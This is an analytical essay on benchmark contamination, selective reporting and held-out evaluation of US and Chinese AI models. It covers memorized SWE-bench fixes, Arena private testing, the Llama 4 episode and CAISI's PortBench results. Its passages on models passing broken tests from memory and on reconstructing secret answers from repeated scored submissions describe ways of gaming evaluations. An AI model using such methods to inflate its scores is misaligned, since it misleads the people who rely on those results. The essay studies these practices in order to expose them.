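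### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten OpenAI and Anthropic models could name the file that needed changing from the text of a bug report and the project's name, without seeing any of its code. The best model named the right file for 76 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On popular projects outside the benchmark, no model got above 53 percent. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out reports that mentioned a file.

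In a second experiment, the models saw only the lines of code just before a fix and had to write what came next. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one part of the real fix exactly in 12 to 32 percent of the tasks. Some fixes are short enough to guess, so the comparison of file names is the stronger evidence.

Some test questions contain their own answers. Aleithan and colleagues found in a 2024 study, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), that for about a third of the successful solutions, the bug report or its comments already contained the fix.

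OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The hidden tests often required details that were missing from the task description. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter with a particular name, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software release that had introduced that parameter.

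OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. Memorization helps more when tasks are flawed, because if the tests reject correct solutions, reproducing the original fix from memory may be the only way to pass.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Over eight months, the leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80 percent must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. It could be passing some because the tests are lax and others because it memorized the solutions.

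In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised existing tasks instead of replacing them. They renamed files and functions throughout each project, changed the order of the code, reworded the bug report and rewrote the code around the bug, without changing what the program did. Every model they tested solved fewer tasks, and renaming caused the largest drop.

| Model | Original tasks solved (%) | Disguised tasks solved (%) | Drop in points |
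|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks only) | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 either way. If the disguise had lowered its score by the same proportion as before, it would have solved four or five fewer. The sample is small, but the result favors the explanation that the models had been relying on familiar code. Some of that familiarity is useful knowledge, though. A programmer who knows a project well would also slow down if someone changed all its names.

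### Do the leading models lose little?

The strongest models of 2024 lost almost nothing on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher on the fresh test. This result gives some support to people who trust public rankings of leading models. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the leading developers may be more careful about their data, or that their models may be good enough to solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. They leaned toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and the company seemed unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

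If ability is the reason, however, the reassurance holds only for easy tests. Suppose a model would solve a share *F* of the questions unaided and has memorized a random share *m* of them. Memory helps only on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, so

inflation = *m* × (1 − *F*)

Memorizing half the questions adds 3.5 points to the score of a model that would otherwise get 93 percent, and 30 points to one that would otherwise get 40 percent. Dividing a model's inflation by the share of fresh questions it gets wrong gives *m*, the share memorized, shown in the last column of the GSM1k table. By that estimate, Llama 3 70B had memorized about as much of the test as the small Yi model, 14 percent against 12, although its inflation was far lower. The estimate is very uncertain for the strongest models, because dividing by a small error rate magnifies sampling error. Even so, when a model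 has nearly solved a test, a small drop on fresh questions is weak evidence that its training data was clean.

Leading models have had more to gain from leaked questions on harder tests. Balunovic and colleagues concluded that most leading models of 2025 were significantly contaminated with the 2024 AIME. Newer models still reproduce code from memory. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents rebuild public software projects from a written specification. Up to 98 percent of the 12-token sequences (a token is a word, symbol or part of a word) in Claude Fable 5's code also appeared in the original.

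There is evidence on the other side too. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark with newly written problem statements, compared leading models' successful solutions with the original code and found too little overlap for the models to have copied it word for word. It also reports that Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excludes those it flags from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

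The leaders' ability is real, but their scores on hard tests built from public material could easily be several points too high. The drops of 6 to 14 points that Chen and colleagues found are only a rough guide, because they tested cheaper or older models, not the strongest of 2026.

### Does inflation differ by country?

Inflation clearly differs by developer, by model size and even between versions from one company. There is much less evidence that it differs between countries. On GSM1k, inflation in American models ranged from −3.8 points for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to +6.3 for Microsoft's Phi-2. The larger model from 01.AI had less than half the inflation of the smaller one, and Meta's two Llama 3 models showed the same pattern.

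That study included very few Chinese models, and the result for one of them depended on the prompt format. A small DeepSeek mathematics model had an inflation of −3.1 points with the standard prompt and +6.4 with another. It scored only 19 percent on GSM8k with the standard prompt and 76 percent with the other, so the negative figure probably reflects trouble with the format rather than clean training.

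The two worst cases in the 2025 mathematics results, Qwen2.5 and QwQ, are both Chinese, which looks bad for China, but both come from one company, Alibaba. On the disguised programming tasks, the Chinese model, DeepSeek's, lost the least. Its lead over the better of the two OpenAI models grew from 26 points to 31, while the OpenAI models changed places. This doesn't show that DeepSeek had cleaner data, because in a preliminary check every model Chen and colleagues tested showed signs of recalling more than 65 percent of the tasks. DeepSeek's model also took twice as many steps on the disguised tasks as on the originals, so it may have made up for lost familiarity by searching more. Gemini's larger drop isn't comparable, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

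Differences between American models can be just as large. In *E2E-SWE*, the maximum overlap with the original code was 98 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 33 percent for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The near-duplicate experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison of American and Chinese models. The same amount of contamination raised scores on the untouched questions by 11.4 points in the American Olmo 3, 9.9 in Alibaba's Qwen3 and 11.4 in Qwen3.5. Because the gains were similar, a national difference in inflation would have to come from how much test material gets into the training data or how strong the models are.

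Outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly, so they are more likely to catch contamination in Chinese models than in the leading American ones. This could make a national difference appear where there is none. Spiesberger and colleagues give a similar warning about Olmo 3, whose contamination was discovered only because its makers were so open.

The language of the fresh test also matters. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in Chinese that subtly changes the conditions of familiar, easy problems. Leading models' performance fell by more than half, but the paper notes that using Chinese may favor models from Chinese companies.

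Settling the question would require giving the same fresh tests, in more than one language, to models of similar strength from several developers in each country. CAISI's private tests provide part of this. Even a small difference in inflation would matter, because the leading models are often only a few points apart. In MathArena's table for the 2025 contests, GPT-5 averaged 91.3 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 88.3, and both models came out after the contests. The real gap would be twice as wide if DeepSeek's score were inflated by 3 points more than GPT-5's, and zero if the reverse were true.

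## How developers choose which results to report

A developer with uncontaminated training data can still give a false picture of its model, because it decides which results the public sees. Before announcing a score, it chooses the test, the rival models for comparison, the number of attempts, the computing power allowed per answer, the prompt, the software around the model and the version of the model to test.

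### The choices behind a published score

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers, four of them Chinese, highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent in only one release. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, was one of the few in wide use.

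This count doesn't prove that anyone hid bad results. Models that produce images or speech need their own tests, and Baack and colleagues read only the main announcements, while developers may publish further scores in technical documents. But a reader who relies on announcements will often find few tests that two models share. Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities, and sometimes a single developer changed its description between releases.

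Developers also choose which rival models to compare theirs with. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its head of generative AI wrote a post, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), that compared one model, Maverick, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The post compared a larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training, with GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Comparing models of similar size or price is reasonable, but a model can beat other cheap models without being near the frontier.

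The number of attempts can change a score enormously. Suppose a model tries a problem *n* times and gets it right *c* times. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts, picked at random from those *n*, is correct is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Evaluators average this over all the problems, as RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains. A model that solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts has a pass@1 of 30 percent and a pass@5 of 92 percent. Both figures are accurate, but a chart that puts one model's pass@5 next to another's pass@1 is worthless.

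Many models also have a setting for how long they think before they answer. Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote, lists Claude Opus 5 separately at "high" and "max" effort. It also marks the GPT-5.5 entry that ran inside OpenAI's Codex software, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Without labels like these, readers can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or more computing.

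### Publishing the best of many

When a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, the part of that score due to luck can be calculated. If all *N* versions are equally good, and each measured score is the true ability plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then

expected best score = true ability + *e*(*N*) × σ

where *e*(*N*) is the average of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column below applies this to Arena, where a margin of error of about 21 points either way, typical of the recently tested models discussed below, corresponds to a σ of about 11 points.

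| Versions tested (*N*) | *e*(*N*) | Expected gain on Arena from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Most of the gain from choosing the best of several versions comes from the first few. On a short benchmark, this gain can be larger than most gaps between leading models. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem in a 30-problem mathematics contest, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so the best of ten runs would average about 91 percent. If the developer instead reported the average of 16 runs for each version, the standard deviation would fall to 1.8 points, and choosing the best of ten equally good versions would add less than 3 points.

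In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's measured score will on average be *e*(*N*) × √(τ² + σ²) above the group's average, and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead will be real. With ten versions, a τ of 20 Arena points and a σ of 11, the winner scores 35 points above average, of which 27 are real and 8 are luck. If the winner were retested, its lead would on average be 27 points.

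### Private testing on Arena

Visitors to Arena (originally Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that infers each player's strength from who beat whom. A model that leads by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests. The 2.7 percent American lead in Stanford HAI's report comes from such votes and is about 40 points, so the best American model would beat the best Chinese one about 56 percent of the time.

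Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the audit after noticing that one of their own models was getting few contests.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many anonymous versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before release and published a score only for the one they chose. To count these versions, the researchers collected about 5,800 Arena contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Arena's separate ranking for images added another 16 for Meta. They found none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers, and the three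 months fell just before Meta launched Llama 4.

In a simulation, Singh and colleagues estimated that choosing the best version adds about 100 points with 10 versions but about 50 points with 20. These figures are hard to reconcile, because by the formula above the first implies a spread of about 65 points between versions and the second a spread of 27.

Their experiments on the live site are more informative. They entered the same small model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Each experiment involved only one pair, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the typical gain.

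Private testing also gives developers data, because they can see the prompts that Arena's visitors send to their models. OpenAI had received an estimated 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models from many developers together received 29.7 percent. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of contests. The highest rate for a model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3 percent.

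Those prompts are useful because some of them recur. About 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

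| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. MMLU is a useful but imperfect audit test here, because a model could become much better at conversation without learning new facts.

Arena also stops showing older models to visitors. The audit found that Arena had dropped 205 of the 243 models this way, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. It retired open models somewhat more often than closed ones. Retirement can distort the ranking because visitors' prompts change over time. A model retired when most prompts were in English keeps its score from that period, and its old contests still affect the ratings of the models it was compared with.

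### Arena's reply and what changed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected much of this. It stated that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the training experiment didn't measure gains on the live site. That objection is fair, so the doubled win rate doesn't show a gain in Arena score.

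The two sides also disagreed about the share of data going to open models. LMArena put it at 40.9 percent and objected that the audit had reported 8.8 percent. But the lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the weights. The audit put those at 8.9 percent and open-weight models at 29.7 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

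LMArena calculated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would raise a developer's score by about 11 points, and that the gain would fade to nothing as new votes came in. A rough check supports the size of this gain. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high, or slightly less with ties. Eleven points is more than a quarter of the American lead over China on the same scale, so the gain could matter in the first weeks after a release if only one side had tested heavily.

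LMArena's calculation covers only luck. LMArena treated real differences between versions as a benefit, since the site helps developers find their best model. That is true if the version they find is better in general, but if it is only better at pleasing Arena's visitors, new votes from the same kind of visitors won't correct the score. LMArena also correctly pointed out that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margins of error, but a developer who can pick the higher score still benefits from that error.

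In September 2025 the site began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes had come in. The new votes correct for luck in the earlier score. Singh and colleagues had gone further, asking for a limit on private versions and permanent publication of every score. In its reply, LMArena kept its rule of publishing results only for models the public can use. LMArena reported in *Celebrating Community Impact* that it had run more than 300 tests before release and evaluated more than 400 public models. That is less than one private test per public model on average, which makes Meta's 27 look unusual.

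### The Llama 4 episode

Meta announced in April 2025 that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell to fifth when Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. The standard version, which anyone could download, ranked 32nd.

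Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customized to appeal to human voters. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, noted that no rule specifically banned customized versions and that Meta had labeled the entry "Experimental". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions.

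Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

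Voters preferred the experimental version, so more votes would not have moved it down to 32nd place. Its score was misleading because nobody could download that version. Arena could test the standard version only because Meta had published the weights. With a closed model, outsiders have no sure way to check that the version on a leaderboard is the one the company sells.

### Why honest evaluators get different scores

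Two evaluators with nothing to gain can also get different scores for the same model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that four common programs for running GPQA Diamond differ in the instructions they give the model or in how much randomness they allow in its answers. When Epoch AI varied these settings for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. Chance alone could explain that range, because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

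The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, matters far more on tests where the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from China's Moonshot AI. Evaluators can use one scaffold for every model, which makes the comparison fairer, or use the one that suits each model best, which is closer to what customers get. The second approach also makes it easier to tune the scaffold to the test.

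Even the interface used to connect to a model can change its score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test in which another model plays the user, between its own interface and the standard one. Scores for open-weight models also depend on the host, because many companies host them and some do it badly. Epoch AI found hosts that refused requests, cut answers short or returned nothing. Amazon's service never received the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model performed equally well at all three levels.

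Most of these faults lower the score. Outsiders are more prone to them because they have to work out how to run a model its developer already knows, usually in a hurry after a release, when hosting is at its worst. Developers will therefore tend to report higher scores than outsiders even when both are honest. The difference should be larger for open-weight models when outsiders run them through other companies' services. Since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, bad hosting could make Chinese developers seem to exaggerate more.

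### Self-reported scores against independent ones

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared developers' scores with outsiders' scores. Sam Donahue carried out the study as a fellow of SPAR, a research program on AI safety and governance. He found 194 cases, across 15 benchmarks, in which a developer and an independent evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95 percent interval of 3.51 to 6.55.

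The study found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. Its main page reports a *p*-value of 0.29, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur 29 percent of the time if there were no real difference. *About This Project* (Donahue 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.13 from a test that compares ranks. Both values are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

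SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model did much of the matching, by grouping the different names for each model and benchmark and by judging whether two evaluators had used the same method when the records didn't make this clear. The project's audit of its own method listed 27 problems, including a bias toward reasoning models and an arbitrary cutoff for outliers.

Other evidence suggests that the average hides large differences between benchmarks. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the scores developers had published for their best models.

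| Model (developer, country) | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic, US) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, US) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, US) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, China) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
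| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, China) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. They average 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2, so the excess on this test is probably well below SPAR's 5 points. That makes sense, because a multiple-choice test involves few choices about software. The two Chinese models have the smallest differences, but two models are too few to draw a conclusion about a country.

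SPAR's 5-point difference includes every case in which an outsider ran a model badly, so it doesn't measure dishonesty. It also leaves out two important ways of misleading people. If a developer never publishes a test result, there is no pair of scores to compare. If a model has memorized the questions, it does well for both evaluators and the difference stays small.

The finding about countries is also weaker than it sounds. The published interval implies that the differences in individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Even if half the 194 pairs were Chinese, the margin of error on the difference between the two countries would be about plus or minus 3 points, and wider if many pairs came from the same few models. A real difference of 3 points would then have about an even chance of going undetected. That is enough to double or erase the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek's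 model on the 2025 mathematics contests.

Single cases also can't show whether American or Chinese developers inflate their scores more. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek V4 did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report had suggested. But the best-documented case of a developer using a flattering model version is Meta's. The SPAR study is good evidence against assuming that only Chinese developers' scores run high, but it can't show that American and Chinese scores are equally inflated.

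## Held-out tests run by outside evaluators

A held-out test uses questions that the evaluator kept from developers or that did not exist when developers trained the model. An outside evaluator can choose the test instead of leaving that choice to developers, and can keep the questions secret.

### Keeping a test secret

An evaluator building a held-out test has to write questions that are not already online, check the answers and limit who sees either. The questions are most exposed during testing. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines without showing the developer the questions. A closed model runs only on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so the evaluator has to send every question there. The company running the servers may promise to delete the questions, but the evaluator can't confirm that it did.

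One set of puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, is called "semi-private" because the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish it but a limited number of third parties may have seen it, as CAISI explains. The foundation keeps another set fully private for a contest in which entries run without internet access.

A secret test can also leak when nobody sees a single question, because each score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions, and a developer who knows none of the answers submits 100 sheets of random guesses. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, which leaves each sheet with about 54 right answers on average. It then takes the majority answer to each question. With *k* sheets and *n* questions, the share it gets right is roughly

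Φ(√(2*k* / π*n*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 sheets that comes to 79 percent, and for ten sheets to about 60. Few developers would do this on purpose, but one that keeps whichever changes raise its score is doing a slower version of it. Evaluators therefore limit how often a developer can submit.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

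In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent, lower than in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI had allowed more computing, used an earlier set of problems and tested a different version of the model, and any of these could account for much of the difference. Even without training on the problems, a developer with access to them can learn which kinds of mathematics to emphasize in training and can use them to choose between versions of a model.

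As a remedy, Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, so that it could compare a model's score on those with its score on the other 250 or so. This would expose only large inflation, because the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points either way for a model that solves a quarter of the problems. The arrangement also gave OpenAI an advantage over every other developer, American or Chinese, so a national comparison that includes OpenAI's FrontierMath scores needs a warning.

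### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

CAISI paid for its own tests, and its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided several of the problems with developers' scores. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw any results, and it ran the model on cloud servers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That check is less reassuring about the scaffold, which a multiple-choice test doesn't use.

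These are some of the scores, in percent. CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, because of technical problems.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
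| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | Public | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46 | n/a | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |

PortBench is CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. V4 matches or comes close to the leading American models on most of the public tests, but is far behind them on both held-out tests.

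The full table is a better guide than the chart CAISI drew from it. The chart sets the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported beside benchmarks from CAISI's set on which V4 trails, as its caption acknowledges. Fixing the set in advance protects the overall estimate from selective reporting, but CAISI could still choose which results to chart afterwards.

### Contamination or harder questions

V4's high score on the public SWE-bench Verified and low score on the secret PortBench suggest contamination, but GPT-5.4 mini's scores fall by almost the same amount. V4 leads it by 1 point on the public test and by 3 on the secret one. If leaked tasks explain V4's high public score, they must have helped GPT-5.4 mini about as much. That is possible, since OpenAI found its own models reproducing memorized SWE-bench fixes, but contamination would then not be a difference between countries.

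V4 also trails badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose questions are public. That test is hard, while the mathematics sets are close to saturated.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation either. One way to compare gaps on easy and hard tests is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5's odds are about 1.5 times V4's on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 times V4's on PortBench. If the tests differed only in difficulty, the ratio should be about the same on both, and V4 would have scored around 49 percent on SWE-bench Verified instead of 74. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 mini 45 percent instead of 73. Leaked tasks or practice on similar tasks could have raised both models' scores. The ratio would also shrink if SWE-bench Verified contained many tasks that nearly every model passes and many that nearly every model fails. The calculation is rough because PortBench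 gives partial credit.

Two programming tests can also measure different skills. In CAISI's later figures, Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench. This 23-point swing between two American models is nearly as large as the 27-point swing between DeepSeek's V4 and GPT-5.5. The larger swing is therefore not proof that DeepSeek trained on the test, since the same reasoning would imply that Anthropic did too.

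The public tests made V4 look closer to the frontier than it was on harder work, but CAISI's results can't show why. To find out, someone would have to write a new test that matches SWE-bench Verified in form and difficulty, as Scale AI did for a test of grade-school arithmetic.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) disagreed with that ranking, reporting that GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

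CAISI tried to get the best performance from the Chinese model. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also switched off the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests to their American models. That makes sense for comparing what developers can build, though the public gets the American models with the filters on.

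Since May, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its results table and added ExploitBench, a public computer security test. That left PortBench as the only test of ability with secret questions. CAISI doesn't give the number of tasks in PortBench, though it does for most of its other benchmarks, and the standard errors are large: GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and V4 scored 43.8 ± 5.4. The scores are precise enough to show that both models trail the American leaders, but not which of the two is better.

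In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ranked the model significantly below the best American models on computer security and above GLM-5.2. The two institutes called the work preliminary. Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall security ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks.

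Results like these also depend on how the test is set up. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21 percent in CAISI's own report, dated two weeks earlier. One of the joint tests capped the number of tokens a model could use, which disadvantages models that reason at length.

More evaluators tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. CAISI ranked it first among open-weight models in cybersecurity in an assessment published on September 17, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their own tests also found the model strong. The security firm Irregular called GLM-5.3 the best open model it had tested, though still behind the leaders. The model completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese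 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), but this is a generous way to count because it ignores failed attempts.

Epoch AI reached a similar ranking without government help. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models and puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These estimates cover only computer security, where a model can be further behind than in mathematics.

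### Can a rival government be a fair judge?

The obvious objection to CAISI is that it belongs to one of the two competitors. The Decoder remarked that it "likely has its own political agenda", and there is evidence for that. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The center has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

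CAISI has nevertheless published results favorable to Chinese models. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1 percent to 91.8. After finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were more expensive to use than comparable American ones, it found in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It is also unclear which result a biased American official would want, because a wide American lead makes the government's policy look successful, while a narrow one helps those who want tighter controls on chip exports.

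The secrecy of the tests is a more serious problem. No outsider can repeat PortBench, the test that most separates the Chinese models from the American ones. An evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of its questions before testing and release the questions once it retires them. Outsiders could then confirm that the evaluator had not changed them to suit the results.

CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so if PortBench questions ever leak through testing, they are more likely to reach an American developer than a Chinese one. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the risk grows each time CAISI reuses the test.

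An agency can also mislead by when it publishes results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. CAISI published its evaluation of R1 that September, along with results for two newer DeepSeek models.

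| Model | Released | Assessment published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026, or later | at least 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 days |

The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 by then, so the report was already out of date as a guide to the best Chinese model.

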